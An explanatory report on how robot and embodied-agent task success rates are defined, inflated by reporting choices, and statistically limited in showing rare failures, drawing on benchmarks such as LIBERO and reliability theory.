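# What reported task success rates hide about the reliability of robots and other embodied agents

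## What does a robot's success rate measure?

A robot's success rate is the share of its attempts at a task that succeed. Companies quote it when they announce a new robot, and researchers use it more than any other measure to compare the programs that control robots. The rate applies to a particular task, room and set of scoring rules, but readers often learn little about them. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) notes that papers commonly give the rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the criteria for success.

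The robots in this report are embodied agents, AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a machine such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a car. Most industrial robots don't qualify because they follow a script, like an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. An embodied agent runs a policy, the learned program that turns what the robot senses into movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA extends a large pretrained model. It takes in camera images and a written instruction ("fold the towel") and outputs robot movements. Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind all build VLAs, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI. To get the best results on a hard task, developers still fine-tune these models on examples of that task.

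### From reset to score

A trial, also called a rollout or an episode, is one attempt at a task, from a set starting state to success, failure or timeout. Someone first resets the scene, putting the objects and the robot's arms where the test plan specifies. The policy then runs until a person, a clock or a second program ends the trial. A VLA needs this outside stop because it produces a continuous stream of movements with no built-in "done" signal (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*). Finally, a person or a program compares the result with the definition of success.

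Mistakes at any of these stages affect the rate. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a simulated test in which five of the 200 starting scenes registered as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had meaningfully acted, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the lab was reorganized, it succeeded in none of eight trials from the same starting positions. They also describe a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Of the three team members watching, two called the run a failure and one called it a success.

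Benchmarks try to control test conditions. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fixes the hardware, workspace layout, lighting and reset procedure so that they are the same for every policy.

### One towel, five success rates

Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts to fold a towel and put it in a basket. In 70 attempts, it folds the towel neatly on the first try within two minutes. In 8, it bunches the towel and starts over, but finishes neatly within two minutes. In 6, it folds the towel neatly but takes between two and five minutes. In 7, the towel reaches the basket in time but is folded crookedly. In 5, the robot folds the towel neatly only after a person pulls the towel back within the robot's reach. In the last 4, the towel ends up in a heap. In this invented example, a company could truthfully publish any of the rates below.

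| What counts as a success (each row relaxes the one above) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A neat fold, in the basket, within two minutes, at the first attempt, without help | 70% |
| The robot may also start over | 78% |
| The time limit rises to five minutes | 84% |
| A crooked fold also counts | 91% |
| Trials in which a person helped also count | 96% |

Differences of this size occur in practice. The bowl-stacking task in RoboDojo counts as complete only if three bowls stand upright in a stack and the robot returns to its starting pose. A run that stacks just two earns 15 points out of 100. *SPECOLA* (2026) reports that π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, completed the task on 19 of 25 layouts and earned exactly 15 points on each of the other six. If two stacked bowls were enough, the same 25 runs would have given a success rate of 100% instead of 76%. The startup Dyna Robotics (2026)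 compared two of its own models and found that both had a task success rate of 99.9%, yet the newer one met the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often. At a new customer site, the quality pass rates were 87% for the newer model and 46% for the older one.

Retries can matter even more than the definition of success. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026), switching off a robot's ability to try again cut its average success rate by 47.5 percentage points, though the size of the drop is uncertain because there were only ten trials per condition. A trial that runs out of time shows only that the robot had not finished when the testers stopped it. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark of robots that move items between bins, therefore separates timeouts from hard failures, such as an item lost outside the workspace.

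An intervention is any moment when a person must pause, reset, help or remotely steer the robot. *Recova* (2026) describes a 14-minute session at four robot stations in which the policy completed 22 of 31 episodes and human control took up 11% of the total station time. The session could be reported as 71% success or as 89% of the time without human control, and a reader who saw only the second number would probably picture a better robot. The company Figure used a strict rule in the household tests it published in September 2026. According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻, a towel had to be fully folded and in the basket, with no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure.

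The table leaves out the reset between trials, even though resetting changes the task. If a person lays each towel flat in front of the robot, the robot never has to find a corner in a crumpled pile. A reset also removes the consequences of the previous failure. A towel that falls on the floor in trial 12 is back in front of the robot for trial 13. In a laundry, it would still be on the floor, perhaps under the robot's wheels.

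### Per step, per task, per hour

People state reliability in three units, and the same performance looks different in each. One example is a 24-hour run by Dyna's earlier model, described in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025). A pair of robots picked cloth napkins off a pile one by one, folded each one four times and dropped it into a bin. They folded more than 850 napkins with a success rate of 99.4%.

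The 99.4% success rate is per task, meaning that about one napkin in 167 failed. Each napkin took six steps, counting the pick-up, the four folds and the drop into the bin. If the steps were equally reliable, each succeeded about 99.9% of the time, since 0.999⁶ is about 0.994. Dividing the average time per napkin (about 102 seconds) by the share that failed (0.006) gives one failed napkin every 4.7 hours.

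The last figure is a mean time between failures. It can differ a great deal from the mean time between assists, which measures the running time between interventions. Rivière and Denain report that the robots spoiled about five napkins during the napkin run but worked the full 24 hours without anyone intervening. The lack of interventions may matter more to a laundry owner than the spoiled napkins.

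Only the hourly measure also depends on speed. The robots worked at about 60% of human speed. At full human speed and the same 99.4% success rate, they would have spoiled a napkin every 2.8 hours.

Some published percentages use none of these units. *RESETTLE* (2026) scores one long task by the share of its three stages that the robot completed, then averages this score with ordinary success rates from three shorter tasks. A robot that completed two stages in every trial would score 67% on the long task without ever finishing it.

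### How steps compound

When a task needs several steps in a row, and any failed step ruins the whole, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of the steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The formula assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently of one another. Under this assumption, even a small failure rate per step greatly lowers the chance of completing a long task. In a video released on 27 January 2026 (date from Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*), a humanoid robot from the company Figure unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a continuous four-minute task of 61 actions that combined walking and handling objects, with no resets or human intervention. If each action succeeded independently 99% of the time, the robot would finish the whole task in about 54% of its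 attempts. To finish 99% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.98% per action, or roughly one failure in 6,000 actions.

Figure did not say how many attempts it made, and The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted the lack of data on error rates. Robots with very different reliability could each produce one completed run. At 95% per action, a robot would get through all 61 actions about once in 23 attempts, so a crew could film a complete run by repeating the task. The video is good evidence that the robot can do the task, and Figure claimed no success rate for it. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain called Figure's dishwasher work the most complete they had found, but noted that the robot handled only larger items and had not shown the skill in new kitchens.

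The steps of a real task are rarely equally hard, so an average success rate per step can also mislead. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that had to pick up two spatulas, flip a pancake, lift it and put it on a plate. The policy picked up the spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 trials, but it lifted the pancake in only five and completed the task in four. Lifting the pancake accounted for 18 of the 19 failures, so improving the first two steps would not have raised the success rate.

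### What recovery changes

A robot that misses a cup can often reach for it again, but the product formula treats every failed step as final. With one extra independent try at each action, the 61-action task at 99% per try succeeds 99.4% of the time instead of 54%. Figure mentions "implicit error recovery" in the dishwasher run, so 54% should not be read as an estimate of that robot's reliability.

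The catch is that the robot has to detect its own failure. Wang and colleagues worked out what happens when the detector is imperfect. Let p be the chance that a step succeeds on one attempt, α the chance that the detector judges an attempt correctly, and k the number of attempts allowed. The chance that the step truly succeeds is then

p* = pα × (1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r), where r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

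and r is the chance that an attempt leads to a retry, whether or not it needed one. For five steps at 80% each, with up to five attempts per step and a detector that is right 93% of the time, they calculate a success rate of 91%, against 33% without retries. Put 61 steps at 99% into the same formula and the answer is about 95%. Most of the missing 5% consists of failures that the detector passed as successes, and further retries cannot help with those, since nothing triggers them. In a test on 90 recorded moments from real robots, all of the detector's errors were of a related kind: it judged failed or unfinished steps to be successes, and never the reverse.

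Recovery raises measured success rates, but by less than the ideal formula would give. *Recova* reports that adding recovery skills raised average success from 77.5% to 87.5%, with the largest gains on ring stacking and pencil packing, where one misplaced piece blocks everything after it. A hard step can also keep success low even when the robot is allowed several retries. *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) estimates 34% success for a task in which the robot must insert two strawberries, with a 30% chance of success per attempt and three attempts allowed for each strawberry. For six strawberries, the estimate falls to 6%.

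Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions, and predictions based on it can be too high or too low. In the shirt-folding tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, two policies always succeeded from three of the starting positions and mostly failed from another. A robot that fails because of where the shirt lies will probably fail again on the second try, so retries help less than the formula predicts. But clustered failures also let a robot finish long tasks more often than independence would predict. For example, a robot might work perfectly except on one morning in a hundred, when low sunlight blinds its camera and every action fails. It would average 99% per action and still complete the 61-action task 99% of the time. Finding out which case applies requires running the whole task many times, because a per-step average can't distinguish them.

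### Harmful failures and tail failures

Success rates generally count task failures, which leave the job undone, but not harmful failures, which injure someone or damage property. A robot can therefore cause harm in a trial that is recorded as a success. In one example by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a run succeeded if an energy bar ended up on a tray and the tray was on the table; collisions with other items did not count as failures. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), which tested policies in scenes with a mirror panel, records contact with the panel as a separate measure and does not end the trial when contact occurs.

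A robot can also fail a task because it behaved as intended. Many robots have safety functions, which are parts of the control system meant to prevent harm, such as a protective stop. A robot that halts because someone has stepped too close may have done what its designers wanted, even though it didn't finish the task. Arkhangelskiy counts an operation that triggers a safety stop as a hard failure, which is reasonable when measuring productivity but would be perverse when measuring safety.

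The failures that matter most may never appear in a test. A tail failure is one too rare to show up in a short test but frequent enough to matter over long use or across many robots. Suppose a robot breaks a glass once in 5,000 dishwasher loads. A test of 100 loads would show no broken glass about 98% of the time, yet a thousand such robots, each doing one load a day, would break a glass every five days on average. A robot that broke a glass once in 200 loads could also easily get a perfect score over 100 loads. The confidence interval for that score, which is the range of true rates that remain plausible after so few trials, includes both breakage rates.

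## Which reporting choices raise a success rate without making the robot more reliable?

Testers can raise a success rate without improving the robot by choosing easier tasks, allowing more time or leaving out the trials in which someone had to help. Few of these choices are dishonest and some make sense in research, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell whether it rose because of them or because the robot got better.

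### Picking tasks after seeing the results

Suppose a company tests a robot 10 times on each of 20 tasks, and the robot's true success rate is 70% on every task. By luck alone, about three tasks in ten will score below 60% or above 80%, and there is a 44% chance that at least one will get a perfect 10 out of 10. If the company publishes only its three best results, they will average about 90%, even though it should expect 70% if it tested those three tasks again.

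Running more trials per task reduces the inflation that comes from reporting only the best tasks. With 100 trials per task, the best three would average about 77%. Selection therefore distorts results most when each task gets few trials, as is usual in robot tests. When the tasks differ in difficulty, part of the gain is real because the robot would do well on the chosen tasks again, but the published rate still wouldn't apply to the tasks the company left out.

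Researchers also have some choice about which benchmark tasks to include in an average. LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket, groups its tasks into suites. *vla-eval* (2026), which draws on a review of 1,704 papers, notes that some papers report four suites and others five. Leaving out a hard suite can raise the average. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) tested Physical Intelligence's π0 model, which averaged 71.9% over four suites but only 45.2% on the one made up of long tasks. Without that suite, its average would have been 80.7%.

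### Picking the best version of the model

Training produces many saved versions of a policy, called checkpoints. *RACE* (2026) points out that a falling training error doesn't show which checkpoint will work best on a robot, so developers have to test them. Testing them is good practice, but the published score tends to be too high if it comes from the same trials that were used to pick the winner. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70% and each gets 20 trials, the winner will score 85% on average.

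The remedy is to retest the best-scoring version on new tasks. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a study of software agents, selected each model's best version on one set of tasks and ran only the selected versions on the final benchmark.

Developers can also tune a model's whole design to a benchmark. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model called VLANeXt, whose developers tried many designs and kept the one that scored best on LIBERO-Plus, a harder variant of LIBERO. Its score of 83.9% on LIBERO-Plus probably overstates how well it would handle a different set of difficulties.

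Readers also can't tell from a model's name which version a group tested. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists π0 at 94.2% on standard LIBERO, more than 22 points above the figure from Grachev and colleagues. The two groups most likely ran differently trained versions or used different settings.

### Familiar objects and rooms

People who collect a robot's training data learn how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds. For this reason, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that someone else run the tests. Their two shirt-folding policies scored 72% and 80%, but a tester could have made either look much better by giving it mostly easy starting positions and the other mostly hard ones. The layout of the equipment can also affect the score. One model's completion rate shifted by 22 percentage points when Arkhangelskiy changed whether the camera and the bin stood on the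 same side.

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) measures how much success rates drop in unfamiliar simulated scenes. The company trained policies on recordings from a simulated green-screen booth, then tested them both there and in scenes with new backgrounds, lighting, objects or instructions, depending on the task. The best policy, an unreleased model from the company itself, had a success rate of 53.9% in the booth and 34.3% in the new scenes. Its success rate at putting a cup on a plate fell from 90% to zero.

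The drop was steeper for a mobile robot that had to carry objects. It succeeded in 70 of 120 trials (58%) in the booth and 6 of 120 (5%) elsewhere, although only the background and the look of the tables had changed and the robot had 30 seconds longer. A company that tested only in the booth could have reported the 58% without discovering the drop.

Companies often describe a test as zero-shot, which means the policy received no training data for the places or objects in the test. The term can leave unclear what was new, since a room can be new while every object in it is familiar. The number of new objects also matters. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, found that only 40 stated how many unseen objects they had used, and half of those 40 had used ten or fewer.

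### When a benchmark becomes too familiar

The whole field tests on LIBERO in familiar settings, and the benchmark is now saturated, meaning that models score too close together to rank with confidence. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports LIBERO scores between 96.5% and 98.1% for six models. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that three models with no robot pretraining also reach these scores, so LIBERO can no longer show what that pretraining adds. Another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), cites an audit in which many claimed improvements on LIBERO were not statistically significant.

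LIBERO scores are high partly because the test closely resembles the training data. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain that the test tasks repeat the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and backgrounds and only slight changes in where the objects start. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, a model reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the model still picked up the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket.

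Grachev and colleagues tested how much a policy needs to learn to do well on LIBERO by building a program that learns no control policy. At each moment, the program searches 1,693 recorded demonstrations for the scenes most similar to the current one, then performs a weighted average of the movements that followed them. It succeeded in 91.7% of trials, outperforming three of the nine VLAs they tested.

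Since October 2025, several groups have rerun LIBERO with something changed. Fei and colleagues varied seven things, including the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. Grachev and colleagues used 420 of the resulting scenes, and *RoboSeed* (2026) used all 10,030. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the robot's hardware setup, for example by twisting a camera mount or wearing down the gripper pads. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) added 22 kinds of disturbance, such as blurred images, delayed movements and a second, distracting instruction.

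| Study | Model | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | π0 | Arm's starting pose | 94.2% | 6.6% |
| Fei and colleagues | π0 | Camera viewpoint | 94.2% | 15.8% |
| Fei and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | Background textures | 97.1% | 92.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | π0 | Object positions (one suite) | over 90% | 0% |
| Zhou and colleagues | π0.5 | Object positions (one suite) | over 90% | 38% |
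| *RoboSeed* | ABot-M0 | Seven kinds of change | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| Cui and colleagues | Eight models pooled | Hardware setup, middle severity | 93.2% | 76.7% |
| Cui and colleagues | Eight models pooled | Hardware setup, highest severity | 93.2% | 50.9% |
| Grachev and colleagues | π0.5 | Seven kinds of change | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| Grachev and colleagues | π0-FAST | Seven kinds of change | 90.6% | 25.7% |
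| Chen and colleagues | π0.5 | 22 kinds of disturbance | 97.0% | 62.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | UniVLA | 22 kinds of disturbance | 79.0% | 39.7% |

Models with nearly equal scores on the standard test can score differently once conditions change. In the LIBERO-MOR tests, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95% before the disturbances, but 57.4% and 49.7% with them. A lookup program lost 9.3 points on the changed scenes, less than any of the nine vision-language-action models (VLAs), and scored higher than seven of them.

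The "after" column comes from simulated tests in which the researchers chose how large to make each change, so it doesn't estimate how these models would do in a factory or a home. Cui and colleagues found that the mildest hardware changes lowered success rates by less than two points. Their harshest ones moved a camera by up to 50 degrees around the workspace, which a factory can prevent by bolting the camera in place. The studies do show that a LIBERO score of 97% applies to one narrow setup, and that some models with such scores fail almost completely outside it.

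Harder benchmarks can lose their value in the same way. One model in the hardware tests had received extra training on the LIBERO-Plus changes. It beat an otherwise identical model without that training by about 20 points when the scene camera moved and about 17 when it turned, because its training had covered those changes. It also did about 5 points better with a different camera lens, but on the other eight hardware changes the two models were within about two points of each other.

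### More time and more tries

Every success rate depends on a time limit, whether or not the limit is stated. Suppose a robot grasps a cup on 30% of tries, needs 20 seconds per try and never knocks the cup over. Its success rate is 30% with a 20-second limit but 88% with a two-minute limit, which allows six tries.

Whether a robot succeeds on its first try or after several matters less to someone who can wait two minutes, but it matters a great deal where a failed try does damage. X Square Robot trained a policy on data from real robots and ran it both on a real robot and in simulation. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in every real trial and in 80% of simulated ones, but one successful simulated run took about ten tries to pick up the spoon, and nearly every simulated run showed the same pattern of repeated tries. A bad grasp doesn't damage a spoon, but when the task was to put a pair of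 glasses on a shelf, a failed try could fold the legs of the glasses and leave them in a position that the policy had never learned to handle. Its success rate on that task was 70% on the real robot and zero in simulation.

Pausing the simulation while a model decides what to do is a more generous allowance. X Square Robot also let GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, control the simulated robot. It succeeded in 36.2% of trials in unfamiliar settings, slightly ahead of the company's own policy at 34.3%. But each decision took more than 30 seconds of reasoning, during which the simulation was paused. The rules allowed up to 100 decisions for a one-minute task, which could add up to more than 50 minutes of reasoning. The company discloses this and says the result does not represent real-time control, but the two percentages alone don't show it.

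### Partial credit

X2Real, the simulated benchmark from X Square Robot, splits each task into stages worth 10 points in total. A robot's progress score is the share of those points it earns, averaged over trials and tasks. In familiar settings, the model DreamZero earned a progress score of 34.21 out of 100 but completed only 4.85% of its trials. On one memory task, it scored 78.8 for progress without succeeding once.

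Success rates and graded progress scores are both useful, and X Square Robot reports them side by side. DreamZero often began a task sensibly but failed at a late step that needed precision. A success rate alone would hide this, because it gives zero both to a robot that completes 90% of every task and to one that never moves. Graded scores also reduce testing time. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a comparison of two policies in which graded scores established a difference in 18 trials, while pass-or-fail scores needed 80. But a progress score is misleading when a company quotes it alone or calls it a success rate, because a robot can earn points for picking up a charger even if it never does what the customer wants, which is to plug it in.

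Loosening the definition of success also raises the success rate. The same survey mentions a hand-control system whose success rate differed by nearly 20 points between two error thresholds. It also traces an often-quoted 94% success rate for a robot that takes objects from another robot's hand. That figure comes from simulation with one shape of object, and it includes trials in which the object passed through the giver's hand because the simulator failed to register the collision.

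### Resets, remote help and edited video

If a robot succeeds alone in 80 of 100 trials, fails in 5 and finishes with a person's help in 15, its unaided success rate is 80%. Discarding the 15 helped trials as invalid raises the rate to 94% (80 of 85), and counting them as successes raises it to 95%. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, makes the help easy to miss because nobody in the room touches the robot.

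Discarding trials can be legitimate if the rule is public and doesn't favor the robot. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* dropped the five test scenes that counted as successes before the robot moved, which lowered the scores, and reported every result out of the remaining 195.

Resets mostly distort measures of speed. A robot that takes 10 seconds per item looks capable of 360 items an hour, but if a worker spends 20 seconds resetting the scene after each item, the real figure is 120. Arkhangelskiy notes that his own speed measure leaves out the time for resets and interventions.

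Viewers may infer a high success rate from a video even when none is given. Cutting together separate takes of each step can hide even more failures than refilming the whole task until it succeeds. Suppose a task has five steps and the robot manages each one 60% of the time. It would complete the whole task in about 8% of attempts. If the crew films each step separately, it needs about eight short takes in total, and the edited video can show the entire task even though the robot never completed it in one go.

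Speeding up a video doesn't change the success rate, but it hides how long the robot was allowed to take. At five times normal speed, a ten-minute job takes two minutes on screen. A single unedited shot at normal speed rules out cuts and shows how fast the robot worked, but it doesn't show how many other takes there were.

### Percentages without a trial count

A success rate of 90% could mean 9 successes in 10 trials or 900 in 1,000. The digits sometimes help, since a rate that rounds to 93% needs at least 14 trials, but readers usually have to guess how many trials were run.

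In 2024, Kress-Gazit and colleagues criticized robotics papers for leaving out trial counts. They also wrote that the papers described training methods in depth but gave few details about how the robot failed, and that most included no statistical analysis. They asked researchers to fill these gaps and to report when each test took place and whether its starting conditions resembled those in the training data.

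One paper's pancake tests show why the number of trials matters. One policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). The researchers calculated an 11% chance that the second policy was the better one. With ten times as many trials and the same success rates, that chance was close to zero.

Practice in the following years was not much better. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested policies on real robots, including the papers behind well-known models from Google, Nvidia and Physical Intelligence. They typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported a confidence interval. Some ran many trials in total. The paper on Google's RT-2 model reports about 6,000, but they were spread over so many tasks that each had only 10 to 15. The survey names one exception, a study outside the 13 in which the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 real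 and 200 simulated trials per condition and tested whether the differences could be due to chance.

Studies of robot hands also tend to run few trials, and some don't report how many. Of the 89 real-robot papers in the *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* survey, 19 gave no trial count. Among the papers that gave a count for each condition, the median was 15 trials and the most common number was 10. Papers from 2025 onward report the count slightly more often than earlier ones, but they don't run more trials.

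### The same choices in software agents

Developers of software agents face many of the same choices. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes both figures from ARC Prize, which verified the 100% run. The 100% score is evidence of what the model can do with suitable software around it, but only the 70.3% score allows a fair comparison with models tested with the standard setup. A robot company does something similar when it tunes the lighting, the gripper and the bins to its own policy.

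Robotics could also borrow a measure called pass^k from software research, where an agent runs k times on each task and the task counts as solved only if every run succeeds. The more lenient pass@k requires just one success in k runs. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task, pass@8 is practically 100%, while pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. This second agent is far easier to deploy because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. Repeated runs take little human time in software, and *Credit Where It Matters* made five attempts at each task and then repeated the whole evaluation three times. On a real robot, each run takes minutes of someone's time.

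### When selection is reasonable

One good defense of short tests is that stricter ones take a lot of time. Under the stricter procedure that *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* proposes, comparing two policies on three tasks would take 942 real trials, or about 16 hours at a minute each, before any repairs or scoring. That is a lot of work for a research group with a new idea. An early paper may only need to show that something is possible, and 20 trials can do that if the researchers claim no more. *NoTVLA* (2025) describes its own 20-trial robot tests as sanity checks, not as its main evidence for broad real-world generalization.

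A company whose robot has one job can defend reporting only that job's success rate. A laundry that buys a napkin-folding robot doesn't need it to open jars, and Figure's robots at a BMW plant had one main job, loading sheet-metal parts. For such a customer, that rate would be more informative than an average over twenty tasks. Testing in familiar surroundings is also fair when the robot will stay in them. A factory can keep the camera, lighting and bins unchanged for years, so the robot should be tested under those conditions. Homes can't be controlled this way, so Figure's tests in rented homes are more relevant to household use than a test in its own laboratory would be.

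The defense works only if the company chooses its tasks before running the trials it reports, or runs new trials after choosing. The company in the first example could honestly decide to sell a robot for its three best tasks. It would then have to test those three again, and the robot would succeed about 70% of the time.

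## How many trials does it take to show that failures are rare?

A robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials might still fail one time in eight. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 tries takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The calculation behind both numbers works for any robot and any task, as long as the trials are independent and the conditions stay the same. Real tests rarely meet these assumptions, so they usually provide weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

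### What 20 perfect trials show

A robot with a true success rate of 90% has a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), so a perfect score in 20 trials is weak evidence that the robot is better than 90%. It is much stronger evidence that the robot is better than 80%, because a robot with a true rate of 80% would get a perfect score only about 1% of the time.

When a robot succeeds in all 20 trials, statisticians usually rule out any true success rate that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate they can't rule out is the p at which p²⁰ = 0.05, or about 86%. The trials therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that the true rate is at least about 86%. The 95% means that testers who always calculate the bound this way will set it too high at most 5% of the time.

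Most tests include some failures, so their results need a confidence interval with both a lower and an upper limit. The widely used Clopper-Pearson method rules out success rates that are too low or too high to fit the result, with a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For a measured success rate of 90%, the interval runs from 55% to nearly 100% after 10 trials, from 82% to 95% after 100, and from 88% to 92% after 1,000.

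Robot tests tend to have wide intervals. With 50 trials, the interval is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide, according to the Toyota Research Institute study *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025). Dyna's run was longer, at more than 850 napkins. With about five spoiled, the interval for its success rate runs from 98.6% to 99.8%, or from roughly one spoiled napkin in 70 to one in 500.

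### The rule of three

A test without failures has a simple formula. Let f be the true failure rate. The chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so

f ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

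| Success rate to show (95% confidence) | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the failure-free test, at one minute per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | Half an hour |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 5 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 50 hours |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | About 47,400 | 21 days without a break |

Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as many trials to show. A test with one failure can still show the same success rate, but it needs over 50% more trials than a test with none.

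Testers have to fix the number of trials in advance or count every trial they ran. If a company restarts the count after each failure and reports only the final clean run, it can make almost any robot look good. A robot that fails 1% of the time needs about 1,900 trials on average to produce 299 successes in a row.

To be likely to pass, a robot also has to be much more reliable than the test is meant to show. One that fails on average once in 1,000 tries has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. One that fails once in 10,000 tries, ten times better than the claim, still has a 26% chance of failing the test. To have a 95% chance of passing, a robot can fail only about once in 58,000 tries. Engineers call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. The failure-free test limits the consumer's risk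 to 5% but doesn't limit the producer's risk, which the company bears. This may explain why few companies volunteer for such a test.

### From trials to hours

The same reasoning works for running time. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program that fails with a small probability p on each input and receives K inputs per hour. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is then very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt), where Kp is the failure rate per hour. Setting the chance of no failure to 5% gives the rule of three again, so after T hours without a failure, the rate could be as high as about 3/T per hour.

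Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once per million hours takes about 3 million failure-free hours. One robot running day and night would need 342 years, and a thousand robots would need 125 days. Hourly failure rates matter because machinery standards grade safety functions by performance levels, which limit dangerous failures per hour. Dyna's robots folded napkins for 24 hours without an intervention. At the same confidence level, that shows only that they needed help less than once every 8 hours on average.

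A buyer may care more about how long the robot will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate this for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A robot that has run for 24 hours without a failure thus has a 75% chance of getting through the next eight-hour shift and a 50% chance of lasting another 24 hours. An observer who already has good reason to trust the robot can expect more. But Littlewood and Strigini find that a thousand-hour test can't show a typical life of a million hours unless the observer essentially believed that figure before the test began.

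A company might try to supply this prior trust by pointing to its earlier products. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company whose five earlier robots were all reliable enough, the chance is 86%, provided that the new robot is similar to the old ones.

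### Why real tests show less than the formula

Suppose one kitchen in 20 has something that always makes a robot fail, such as a glossy black worktop, and the robot never fails anywhere else. A company that runs 3,000 trials in a single kitchen will most likely pick one without the problem and see no failures. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below 0.1%, although the average across kitchens is 5%. Extra trials in the same kitchen can't reveal the problem. To rule out a problem this common with 95% confidence, the company would have to test the robot in 59 kitchens without finding it.

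Conditions also change over time as gripper pads wear, the light shifts with the seasons and people move furniture. The shirt-folding policy that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested stopped succeeding after someone reorganized the lab. Littlewood and Strigini argue that any software reliability figure applies only to a product in a particular environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert it into a figure for a different environment.

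Scoring mistakes also limit how low a failure rate trials can confirm. In the Toyota study, a second group of people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of those they rechecked. That much disagreement hardly matters when a robot succeeds half the time, but it is too much to confirm a failure rate of 0.1%.

Each software update partly restarts the count, because the old trials tested a different program. Littlewood and Strigini note that fixing one fault can introduce another, possibly worse, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the system for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure. Learned policies have this problem too. Barreiros and colleagues fine-tuned a general model to turn a cup upside down in simulation, and it became much worse at the task. It succeeded in 33.5% of 200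 trials, and in 89 of the 200 the robot never left its starting pose.

How much of the old evidence still counts depends on how much the update changed, which is hard to judge for a retrained neural network. In the worst case, none of it counts. A company with 100 robots running day and night collects 33,600 robot-hours in two weeks. If it updates the policy that often and one version has no failures, this shows at most that the robots running that version fail less than once in about 11,000 robot-hours.

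### Claims beyond the reach of testing

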